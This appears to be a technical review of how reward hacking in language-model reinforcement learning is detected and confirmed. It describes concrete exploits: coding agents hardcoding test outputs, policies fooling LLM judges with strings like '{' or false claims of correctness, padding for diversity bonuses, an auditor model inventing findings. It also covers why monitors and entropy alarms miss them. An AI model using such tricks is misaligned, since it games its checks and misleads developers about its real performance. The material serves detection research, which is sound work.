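The detector was a logistic regression, a formula that weights several measurements and turns them into a probability. It used only measurements from the earlier checkpoint: the reward, the scores of two LLM judges and the gap between them, the reward model's uncertainty, the KL divergence, response length, distinct-1, distinct-2 and repetition of three-word sequences. Abahana fitted it to 70% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

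The detector's AUROC was 0.821. This is the probability that it ranks a random exploit above a random non-exploit, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. At the chosen threshold, its recall (the share of exploits it caught) was 78.9% and its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 16.7%. For a test set of 576 pairs, these rates give roughly the following counts.

| | Exploit followed | No exploit followed |
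|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 150 |
| No alarm | 8 | 388 |

The false-positive rate is about 28%. The probability of an exploit was 6.6% overall, 16.7% when the detector raised an alarm, and 2% when it didn't. This makes the detector useful for deciding which responses to read first. Abahana recommends it for that purpose, but not for certifying that a run is safe.

These counts depend heavily on the threshold and the type of detector. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had almost the same AUROC (0.813) but caught only 4 of the 38 exploits, with about 13 false alarms. The test set is also small enough that, with 38 exploits, a measured recall of 79% is compatible with a true value from about 64% to 89%.

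The figures don't give an error rate for diversity alone, because the detector also used the judges' scores. The previous Claude score was the most influential measurement in the formula, and most developers don't have a separate quality score for every response during training.

### More variety, more risk

In the fitted formula, responses with a low distinct-1 or a lot of repetition were less likely to precede an exploit, which is the opposite of what we would expect if repetitive writing were a warning of exploitation. Raising distinct-1 by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of an exploit by 1.56, and raising repetition by one standard deviation multiplied them by 0.71. Distinct-2 was more consistent with repetitive writing being a warning, since the same increase multiplied the odds by 0.75.

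Abahana warns against reading these signs causally. The measurements are correlated, and each weight describes how the risk changes with one measurement when the others are held fixed. For example, longer responses usually have a lower distinct-1, but in this formula greater length and higher distinct-1 both raised the risk.

The diversity measures also scored each response separately. If a policy ended every reply with the same offer of further help, distinct-1 would barely change, because the wording within each reply could still vary. The result is therefore evidence against treating repetition within a response as an early warning of exploitation, but it doesn't show whether a phrase that recurs across prompts is a sign of it.

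### How many of the 127 were exploits?

The labels themselves may be unreliable. Both scores changed in 448 of the pairs, which divide as follows.

| | Claude's score rose | Claude's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward rose | 100 | 127 |
| Learned reward fell | 122 | 99 |

If the two scores had moved independently, about 115 pairs would have landed in the exploit cell. The actual number was only slightly higher. The pattern therefore does not show a policy systematically gaining reward at the expense of quality, although a reward unrelated to quality is still a bad reward.

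The detector's weights also suggest that the apparent exploits could be due to chance. A high Claude score at the earlier checkpoint raised the predicted risk, and a high learned reward lowered it. Regression to the mean would produce both effects. A response with an unusually high Claude score will probably be followed by one with a lower score, and a response with an unusually low reward by one with a higher reward. When both happen, the pair meets the definition of an exploit.

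Abahana also reports that 38 of the 64 prompts had more than one exploit and concludes that exploitation is concentrated in particular prompts, but scattering the 127 exploits at random would also give about 38 such prompts. The study has no human ratings, and each judge scored each response only once.

The random split may also have inflated the detector's measured performance. Pairs from the same prompt and training run could appear in both the fitting and test data, so the detector may have learned the quirks of those prompts and runs. Abahana acknowledges this and treats the AUROC as a measure of performance within this collection, not on new prompts or policies.

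### The same detector at other base rates

Even if these error rates held for other runs, the value of an alarm would depend on how common exploitation was. In Abahana's data, exploits made up 14.5% of pairs from PPO with no KL penalty and none from the DPO and supervised fine-tuning runs. The table applies the detector's recall and false-positive rate to 1,000 pairs at different base rates of exploitation.

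| Share of pairs that are exploits | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 276 | 3% |
| 6.6% | 52 | 260 | 17% |
| 14.5% | 114 | 238 | 32% |
| 30% | 237 | 195 | 55% |

At a base rate of 1%, a developer would investigate about 35 alarms for each real exploit found. With the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 28% to 0.8% for half the alarms to be correct.

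Detectors that look for exploits in finished work can have much lower false-positive rates. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested six language models as detectors of this kind. The best three had an AUROC of 0.96, and two of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash, had false-positive rates of 2.2% and 3.5%. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.817 and a false-positive rate of 35.3%, close to the figures for Abahana's detector. The tasks differ, though, because Abahana's detector had to predict an exploit before it appeared.

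When exploits are rare, most of even a good detector's alarms can be false. If 1% of cases are exploits and a detector catches all of them with a false-positive rate of 2.2%, only 31% of the cases it flags are exploits.

### Exploits fitted to each task

In programming, an exploit often has to match a task's tests, so the code differs from one task to the next.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a visible set of tests as often as they liked. These tests checked each feature separately, while a hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might group records, and a hidden test might join two tables and then group the result. *SpecBench* measured exploitation as the visible pass rate minus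 the hidden pass rate.

Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how it searched for solutions. The gap tended to widen as programs got larger. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs from a stored table.

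Such a table contains the inputs and outputs of one set of tests, so it would share little text with a fake database or a fake parser. A developer who searched the agents' code for a recurring phrase could miss all three.

The gap overstates deliberate exploitation, because an agent that builds each feature honestly but fails to make them work together gets the same result as one that cheats. The agents were also revising their code against the tests, not learning through reinforcement learning. Still, the memorised tests show that code can pass the checks without doing what the task requires and without resembling the code for any other task.

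In such cases, the strategy repeats. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), the most common exploit by far was to open a file called `test_cases.json`, find the expected outputs, and write code that returned them. A developer who logged the agent's actions would see the same file opened every time. But reading the file doesn't count as reward hacking in the study, because an agent can look at the tests and then solve the problem properly. An alarm on that action would also flag honest agents.

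*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other ways agents fit their work to a test. Their code can depend on test file names, sample inputs, expected strings or a path that exists only on the test machine. Other agents search the web for the published fix to the bug they have to repair. A copied fix may be correct and well written, so its text doesn't show where it came from.

Templates are probably a weaker sign of exploitation than published work suggests, because templated exploits are easier to find. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in a judge and had an AI agent audit the resulting training runs. The agent's three successes mainly involved particular words, layouts and other template-like shortcuts. The team cautions that finding subtler exploits may require a closer comparison of meaning or a human reviewer.

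Known cases can overstate the sensitivity of low diversity if reviewers find templated exploits more easily than others. Suppose half of all exploits use a template, and reviewers find 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Templated exploits would then make up 80% of known exploits, so an estimate based on known cases would put the sensitivity at 80% when the true figure was 50%.

### Narrowing that surface measures miss

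The usual diversity measures don't detect some kinds of narrowing. Ten stories can differ in characters, setting and vocabulary and still all move from a loss to a quiet consolation. Their distinct-n would be high, and their embeddings might be far apart because the stories are about different things.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examined the emotional arcs of stories and the types of openings they used. Both became less varied even in a model trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged those methods by variety of wording and embeddings, so a method could score well and still produce stories with similar arcs and openings.

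The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploited and amplified preferences implicit in the data. If that is right, the standard diversity measures missed a case of exploitation. But readers may have had good reason to prefer the favoured arc, in which case the narrowing would be collapse without exploitation.

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier studies, which counted recycled words or measured distances between embeddings without specifying which properties of a story should vary. The paper instead examines theme, emotion and style. But developers who use this approach have to choose the properties in advance, and an exploit may show up in one they didn't choose.

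### When the policy exploits a diversity bonus

When training also rewards variety, a policy can exploit the reward without its outputs becoming less diverse. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, sampled several responses to each prompt and rewarded the policy when their embeddings differed. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the main reward depended only on the final answer, and the policy learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text to make its responses more varied. For example, after working out how many coins Gretchen had, it added a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

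The researchers tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity bonus by the similarity between the response and the prompt. The policy then added text that was only superficially related to the prompt. For example, after solving a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks, it added one about how many minutes Bobby walked his dog. The exploit did not appear when a reward model scored the whole response instead of just the final answer.

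A low-diversity alarm would have missed these responses, because the policy was exploiting its reward by being diverse. An accuracy check would also have missed the problem, because the answers were right.

How a bonus measures variety also affects what the policy learns. In another experiment, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit, then sampled it 100 times.

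| Training reward | Recommendations out of 100 | Effective number of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Quality plus average distance between pairs | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 2.6 |
| Quality plus a determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others 1 each | 3.4 |

The last column is the reciprocal of the collision probability, calculated from the counts. With the average-distance bonus, two cities made up 85% of the recommendations. Repeating two distant cities can produce a larger bonus than naming several cities that are closer together. Suppose four responses name two cities twice each, and the cities are at a distance of 1. Four of the six pairs contain different cities, so the average distance is 0.67. Four different cities that are all 0.6 apart average 0.6, so the bonus favours the set with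 only two cities.

The determinant is calculated from the whole table of similarities and measures the volume the embeddings span. Any exact duplicate reduces it to zero. In the same example, if distance is one minus cosine similarity, the set with two cities scores 0 and the set with four scores about 0.48.

A better diversity measure doesn't remove the conflict with quality, so choosing a model by its diversity score alone can mean choosing the worse one. On a set of general instructions, giving the determinant more influence raised distinct-4 from 0.69 to 0.96 but cut the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44.

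*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that a policy can earn a diversity reward with responses that are irrelevant, malformed, too long or different only on the surface. Its training method therefore gives no diversity credit to a response whose quality is below a threshold for that prompt. It also penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and broken formatting. These rules guard against known tricks, and the quality score used for the threshold can be wrong.

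The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) extends the warning to any diagnostic that developers use to stop a run early or add to the training objective. Both uses put optimization pressure on the diagnostic, but in different amounts. Stopping repetitive runs applies pressure only through the choice among runs, while including diversity in the reward means every update can teach the policy how to raise the score.

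### Entropy thresholds on a training dashboard

Practitioners often watch token entropy while a model trains. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on runs with one or a few GPUs, recommends intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. It also states that in most failed runs, warning signs appear in entropy and four other measurements 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks.

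That claim is about runs that failed. Calculating the false alarm rate would also require the number of healthy runs that crossed the same threshold, which the guide doesn't give. Verma describes the thresholds as starting points that developers should adjust to their own runs.

A single minimum entropy threshold is hard to justify across tasks. Entropy was between 2.6 and 3.8 in one group of Verma's runs and about 0.4 to 0.5 in another, but Verma warns that the two ranges can't be compared because different tasks put entropy on different scales. Some of the low-entropy runs were learning well, so Verma advises reading entropy together with results on separate test questions.

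The entropy floor is best at catching failures that don't involve exploitation. In the first version of Verma's search agent, which answered questions by looking things up, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent's attempts became alike, their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled. The alarm would have correctly flagged a problem, but looking for a faulty grader would have wasted time.

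A drop in held-out accuracy, rather than low diversity, revealed Verma's clearest case of exploitation. The reward was the sum of scores for correctness, use of evidence, cost, repeated searches and valid tool calls, so the agent could earn points for good research habits without getting the answer right. By step 1,000, the training score had climbed to about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. This drop was visible about 300 steps before the run broke down, around step 1,302.

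Other failures involve more variety. Verma rewarded the search agent for keeping its entropy high, but when the bonus was too large, the agent learned to produce incoherent noise. In four later runs, the number of search steps per question became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests treating a rise to 1.5 times the usual number as a warning, though that figure comes only from these runs.

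### Failures in which entropy rises

Li, Im and Li (2026) found in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* that entropy rises repeatedly as agents are trained. Their agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation and shopped on a simulated website. Entropy fell at first, as the agents learned to write valid commands. It then rose sharply, often while the reward stalled or fell, before subsiding and rising again.

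The researchers sampled 1,024 attempts at each of several checkpoints to see what the agents were doing. When entropy surged, so did the share of sentences repeated within a response. The shopping agents also more often selected product features that weren't on the page. The text therefore became more repetitive even as the policy's next-token probabilities became more spread out.

A low-entropy alarm would have been wrong in both phases. It was most likely to go off early, while the agents were learning the required format, and it would not have gone off during the surge.

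Li and colleagues trace the surges to interference between good and bad attempts. The model represents both in much the same way internally, so an update that makes a bad attempt less likely also makes similar good ones less likely. The effect on entropy follows from the identity

dH/dt = −Cov(log π(y), d/dt log π(y))

where H is the entropy of the policy's responses, π(y) is the probability of response y, and the covariance is positive when the likelier responses are the ones gaining probability. If likely responses are losing probability, the covariance is negative and entropy rises. This is a failure of learning. The falling reward makes exploitation an unlikely cause, because an exploit would keep the reward up.

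The identity contains the probabilities of the responses but not their quality, so entropy can move the same way whether or not a response deserves its reward. An exploit that starts out rare can even raise entropy as it spreads. Suppose a policy gives its usual answer 99% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. Its entropy is 0.08 bits. Entropy rises to 1 bit when the exploit reaches 50%, and returns to 0.08 bits only when the exploit reaches 99%. Entropy never falls below its starting value, so the alarm would not go off. If the policy's other answers were varied to begin with, entropy would fall as the exploit spread, so the direction of the change depends on the starting policy as well as on the exploit.

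In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a more careful rule for training research agents. A policy should become more certain as it learns, so they don't treat falling entropy alone as a failure. They intervene only when a sustained fall coincides with a plateau in reward, and then return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus.

This rule should reduce false alarms about stalled learning, as intended, but it would miss more exploitation. It raises no alarm when entropy falls while reward rises, and that pattern could mean either successful learning or a spreading exploit, because a policy that has found an exploit usually earns more and more reward.

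### A limit on any monitor of the training record

Combining entropy with other training measurements can't fully solve this problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if the only information about correctness comes from the verifier, no monitor of the training record can distinguish a run with exploits from one without them, even if the record includes every prompt, response, reward, probability and parameter update.

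The proof compares two hypothetical situations with the same starting policy, prompts, training method and verifier. The verifier accepts only correct responses in one situation, but also accepts some wrong responses in the other. It gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same updates and distribution of responses, and any measure of diversity would behave identically. A monitor that raises an alarm in 60% of runs with exploits must therefore raise one in 60% of the matching runs without them. Its sensitivity equals its false-positive rate, so an alarm doesn't change the probability of an exploit.

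The theorem covers cases in which both situations are possible as far as anyone knows, but often a developer can rule one out. For example, when a policy answers every mathematics problem with a single bracket, the developer can tell that the answers aren't all correct. The developer can do so by knowing what an answer looks like, which is information about correctness that the verifier didn't supply.

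Low diversity could also be informative on average, if templates are more common in runs with faulty graders than in runs with sound ones. Moya and colleagues' result doesn't rule that out, but someone would have to check the answers in a large sample of both kinds of run to establish the difference and measure it.

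## Once a template appears, how can one test whether it is an exploit?

A template is an exploit if the grader gives it more reward than it deserves and that undeserved reward made it spread. The training record alone can't establish this. Moya and colleagues proved that a run with a flawed grader can leave the same record as a run with a sound one. A developer therefore needs something beyond the record, such as answers known to be wrong, a better measure of quality or a second training run.

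The five tests below are ordered from least to most compute. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used versions of most of them to study which flaws in an LLM judge a policy exploits first. Their audits took about 12 hours on a small GPU, while a single training run took nearly five hours on average on a much larger one.

### Compare with the model before reinforcement learning

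A developer can give the same prompts to the trained policy and to the checkpoint saved just before reinforcement learning, then count how often the template appears in each set of responses. If it was equally common before reinforcement learning, the reward may have preserved it but didn't make it more common, and the earlier training data are the likelier source. If it has become much more common, something in reinforcement learning probably caused the increase.

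Outsiders often can't run this test because they don't have the earlier checkpoint, but they can with Olmo 3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared its checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning to test whether the training had made the model give more weight to its grader's preferences, and found no such effect.

A template becoming more common during training doesn't show that it is an exploit, because successful training also makes good habits more common. A low count before training doesn't rule out an exploit either, because training can reinforce even a rare pattern once the policy produces it. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as 0.075%. At that rate, with 256 responses per training step, the policy would produce it about once every five steps.

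### Attach the template to wrong answers

Next, the developer gives the grader wrong responses to questions with known answers. Some contain only the template, some a wrong answer with the template, and some the same wrong answer without it. If the grader accepts 5% of the plain wrong answers and 40% of those with the template, it has a flaw that the template triggers. If the grader gives scores instead of verdicts, the developer compares average scores.

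The developer should test the exact wording the policy uses. Lyu and colleagues found that a single string's false positive rate could differ from the average for similar strings by up to 67 percentage points. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the original model. Fine-tuning had raised the average acceptance rate for empty symbols only modestly, but Lyu and colleagues found that the rate for a lone "{" was 13% with the original model and 63% with the fine-tuned verifier.

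A high false positive rate shows that the grader has a flaw, but the policy may not be using it. If the developer tests the template only by itself, a low rate can also be misleading. For example, a claim to have worked carefully may not fool the grader on its own, but may still lead it to accept a plausible wrong answer that comes before the claim.

### Compare matched responses

When a template is only part of a real answer, the developer can delete it from some responses and add it to others, leaving the rest of each response unchanged, and have the grader score both versions. The average difference is how much the template adds to the score. OpenAI's comparison of goblin and goblin-free outputs from the same task was a looser test because those outputs could also differ in other ways.

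The template may deserve its bonus if readers find it useful. Careless editing can also create a false bonus, for example if a later sentence refers to the line the developer removed.

The opposite mistake is possible when a template helps the policy write a better answer. Suppose a model lists the quantities in a word problem before solving it, and the list prevents errors. If the developer deletes the list from a finished solution, the grader may give the same score, because the model has already used the list to avoid those errors.

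### Rescore with a gold check

The developer can score the templated responses with a gold check, separately from the other responses, because improvement elsewhere can hide a decline among them. If their training reward rises while their gold score stays flat or falls, that points to exploitation.

If the developer substitutes a second LLM judge, its agreement with the training grader is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the two may share biases. However, they may disagree because they apply different standards, not because the training grader made an error.

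Checking responses against an answer key can mislead if the check depends on formatting. Lyu and colleagues used a rule that compared the last boxed answer with the stored solution. It agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses, and all five disagreements were correct answers that the policy hadn't boxed. If training had taught the policy to leave out the box, measured accuracy would have fallen even if its answers were still just as accurate.

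### Block the template or change the reward, then retrain

Retraining is the most direct test of cause. The developer can repeat the run from the same checkpoint with no reward for the template, or correct the part of the reward that seems to favour it. Gold scores should then improve if the template was an exploit and fall if it was useful. The template's disappearance would not show that it was an exploit, because a policy would also abandon a useful phrase that lowered its reward.

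If one removes the suspected bonus without blocking the template and the template no longer spreads, the bonus was the cause. This doesn't show that the template is an exploit, because removing a deserved bonus would have the same effect.

A policy may also move to another exploit. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy had exploited, the policy switched to another, and exploitation started only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in another run. A developer who looked only at overall quality might see little improvement and wrongly conclude that the original template was not an exploit.

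If a template is penalised, the exploit that replaces it may be harder to detect. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a set of parameters that the developer removes after training. This also prevented hacks that the monitor had missed, but the experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

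Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, show that changing the reward can reduce exploitation. They trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Under two rewards that scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was more robust, but keeping false alarms low also required including models with no hidden behaviours.

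Training runs differ by chance, so a single repeat is weak evidence. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of how traits pass from a judge to a policy through scores, reduces this noise by pairing runs that start from the same policy but use different judges. Comparing the paired runs cancels most of the reward the judges share, which can reveal a trait's signal even when it is only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect.

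### Exposure, and why a flaw may go unused

Lyu and colleagues set out to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure, which they express as the number of rewarded responses expected at each training step:

exposure = N × propensity × FPR

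N is the number of responses per step, and propensity is how often the starting policy produces the pattern.

One of their policies wrote "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct", or something like it, in 2.13% of its responses. The judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the policy would produce it about 5.5 times and earn a reward about 3.3 times:

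256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.33

The same policy also claimed that its answer was correct and could be proved by certain theorems, without doing any of the work. The judge accepted this claim 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of responses, for an exposure of about 1.35. The policy instead exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim, starting at step 60, although a developer who looked only at the FPRs would have expected it to exploit the theorem claim first.

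#### The experiment

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the policy, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They tracked 14 kinds of response that contained no real work, including empty symbols, gibberish, fake system messages and openers such as "Thought process:". To measure each judge's false positive rate, they submitted one typical string of each kind as the answer to 471 problems. Each judge had the same prompt and settings as in training.

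Without intervention, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses contained one of these patterns, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained the policy to produce the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the 14 strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every string had each percentage once. This let them vary how often the policy produced a string (its propensity) independently of how often the judge wrongly accepted it (its false positive rate, or FPR).

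The researchers then ran GRPO for 300 steps with no KL penalty and with the judge as the only source of reward. Every ten steps, they measured the share of test responses that fitted a given pattern, were wrong according to the answer key and still satisfied the judge. They counted a pattern as exploited once this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive measurements.

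Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four judges with three starting policies and either hard or easy problems. Another nine tested whether the results carried over to three further judges, and the other three used a policy with no planted patterns.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure (false positive rate multiplied by propensity) in all 12, the highest false positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest propensity, so only exposure identified it. A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit the judge. Policies from all three starting points exploited Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, but policies from only one exploited the less accurate original.

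Exposure had a smaller advantage over FPR in predicting whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all, with an AUROC of 0.974 across the 24 runs, compared with 0.937 for FPR. Many patterns had an FPR near zero, so FPR alone could rule them out. Exposure helped most in choosing among flaws that the judge would accept.

It also predicted timing. The relationship in the main runs was

ln(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 ln(exposure)

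so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to exploitation. For the "advanced algorithms" claim, this gives about step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs within 300 steps.

#### Blocked patterns and planted pairs

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions in advance for ten more runs. Four of these repeated an earlier run with one pattern blocked. In two of the four, blocking the pattern with the highest FPR did not change which pattern the policy exploited first. In another, blocking the pattern that the policy had originally exploited shifted exploitation to the one with the next-highest exposure. The prediction failed in the fourth run, where the expected replacement was a fake system message with an FPR of 30%. The judge was already accepting 26% of all responses, so producing the message brought little advantage.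 FPR alone predicted none of the four results correctly.

The main runs were artificial because planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In the remaining six runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher FPR. The table shows one run for each pair.

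| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity | FPR | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Advanced algorithms" claim | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Theorem claim | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Theorem claim | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
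| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure came first and exploitation began within the predicted range. But it began before the middle of the range, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so the timing formula is less reliable than the ranking.

#### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts where exploitation starts, but not necessarily which template the policy ends up with. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the judge accepted about a fifth of all responses at the start. It accepted both patterns more often than that, and "{" spread first because the policy produced it more often. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, the rate for "{" itself. Responses with "{" then earned little advantage, while those with "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the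 time, still earned one.

The second pattern replaced the first by step 300 in three of the four runs in which it had the higher FPR. In the fourth, the policy stopped producing the second pattern before it could replace the first. A template found late in a run may therefore have replaced an earlier exploit. Blocking the latest template and resuming from a late checkpoint could bring the earlier one back.

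#### Exploitation only on hard prompts

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 21 hard-problem runs with planted patterns and in none of the 12 easy-problem runs. Before training, it solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 failed to spread on the easy problems, although much lower exposures were enough on the hard ones.

GRPO's scoring within groups explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses to a prompt, each accepted response gets an advantage of

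√[7(1 − q) / (8q)]

At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. At those rates, an accepted response has an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem but only 0.7 on an easy one, so an accepted exploit pushes the policy more than two and a half times as strongly on a hard problem.

Rejected attempts matter as well. A pattern with an FPR of 61% succeeds far more often than a typical response to a hard problem, but slightly less often than a typical response to an easy one. Lyu and colleagues accounted for this in a second score

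propensity × (FPR − q₀) / √[q₀(1 − q₀)]

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. The score is positive only when a pattern does better than the policy's usual output. It raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by giving lower ranks to the high-exposure patterns that never spread on easy problems. This was a secondary analysis, so it needs confirmation in new runs.

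These results agree with the earlier calculation, in which an exploit dominated only where correct answers were rare. That calculation assumed a KL penalty, which these runs lacked, so two different mechanisms lead to the same prediction. The hard and easy problems in the experiment also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. In practice, a developer can compare how often a template appears on hard and easy prompts. If it appears mostly on hard prompts, exploitation is more plausible, but an honest admission of uncertainty would also appear mostly on hard prompts.

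#### How far the results go

Planting the patterns made exploitation common enough to study, so the 12 cases in 36 runs can't be used to estimate how often it happens in ordinary training. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. Larger policies can find these exploits unaided, as Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy did with "Thought Process:".

The 12 cases also came from only three starting policies. The planned test of whether a larger planted dose causes more exploitation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), although the share of patterns exploited rose from none at the lowest dose to 7 of 112 at the highest. The planted pairs are stronger evidence that propensity matters, because they had their own starting policies and recorded predictions.

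All 14 patterns were already known, and this kind of audit can't calculate exposure for an exploit that nobody has thought of. The detectors also looked for responses with no real work in them, so the audit hasn't shown that exposure ranks habits such as self-praise or extra length, where the rest of the answer is real. There is some reason to expect it would, because two planted mannerisms in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment were apparently too rare to spread.

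Newer judges can have this weakness too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems but almost none of the other strings. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5% of the problems, and Lyu and colleagues didn't train against it because this maximum exposure was so low.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why a trait becomes more common during training. The paper, by the safety organisation Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that change how often a trait appears. The researchers verified the framework empirically across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Their main concern is misaligned traits, but a template is also a trait whose frequency a developer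 can count.

The Price equation, a separate and much older result from evolutionary biology, shows how such accounting can work. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* gives it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[wΔz]/w̄

*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) splits change into two terms, the first due to selection and the second due to transmission. To apply this to a template, let z be 1 for a response that contains the template and 0 for one that doesn't, and let w be the factor by which an update changes that response's probability. The update doesn't change whether a given text contains the template, so Δz is zero and only the selection term remains.

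Suppose 10% of responses contain the template, and an update gives each of them a weight of 1.2 while the others keep a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.02 and the covariance between a response's weight and whether it contains the template is 0.018, so the template's share rises by 0.018/1.02, to about 11.8%. This calculation gives the exact growth but doesn't show why the weight is 1.2, which could be because of the reward, an entropy bonus or a side effect of learning something else.

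*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* goes a step further by linking the change in a trait to the scores. For a small GRPO update,

change in trait ∝ Σ A(c) k(c)

where A(c) is the advantage of response c, and k(c) measures how far making that response more likely also strengthens the trait. The response itself needn't show the trait. If well-rewarded answers without a template tend to have a positive k for it, the template can grow even though the grader gives it no bonus.

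People have trouble predicting such side effects. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports on a contest to predict how fine-tuning a model for one of 24 tendencies would change the others. The best outside entry had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the results, where the highest possible was about 0.85, and 0.28 if its blank predictions counted as zero. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so the effects of reinforcement learning may be easier or harder to predict, but the result is still a reason to measure spillover rather than assume there is none.

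Separating the reward's effect from other training pressures could show that the reward made a template more common. It would not show that the template was an exploit, because deserved and undeserved rewards affect the model's update in the same way. The developer would still need to check the outputs against a gold-standard measure of quality.

### One template, two verdicts

Suppose two companies each train a model to answer physics homework questions. After training, both models write "Units check: both sides agree" just before the final answer in 88% of their responses, up from 3%. The figures below are invented, for a case where both companies' graders accept every correct answer and the line is equally common in right and wrong answers.

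| Test | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward before and after training | 0.53 → 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Wrong answers accepted without and with the line | 6%, 7% | 6%, 41% |
| Average reward lost by deleting the line | Less than 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy against the answer key before and after training | 50% → 69% | 50% → 49% |
| Accuracy after retraining with the line blocked | 61% | 60% |

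The template and the reward curves look almost the same at both companies. At company B, the policy is exploiting the reward. The grader gives wrong answers credit for including the line, and accuracy hasn't improved. Blocking the line leaves the policy with more to gain from learning physics, so accuracy rises from 49% to 60%.

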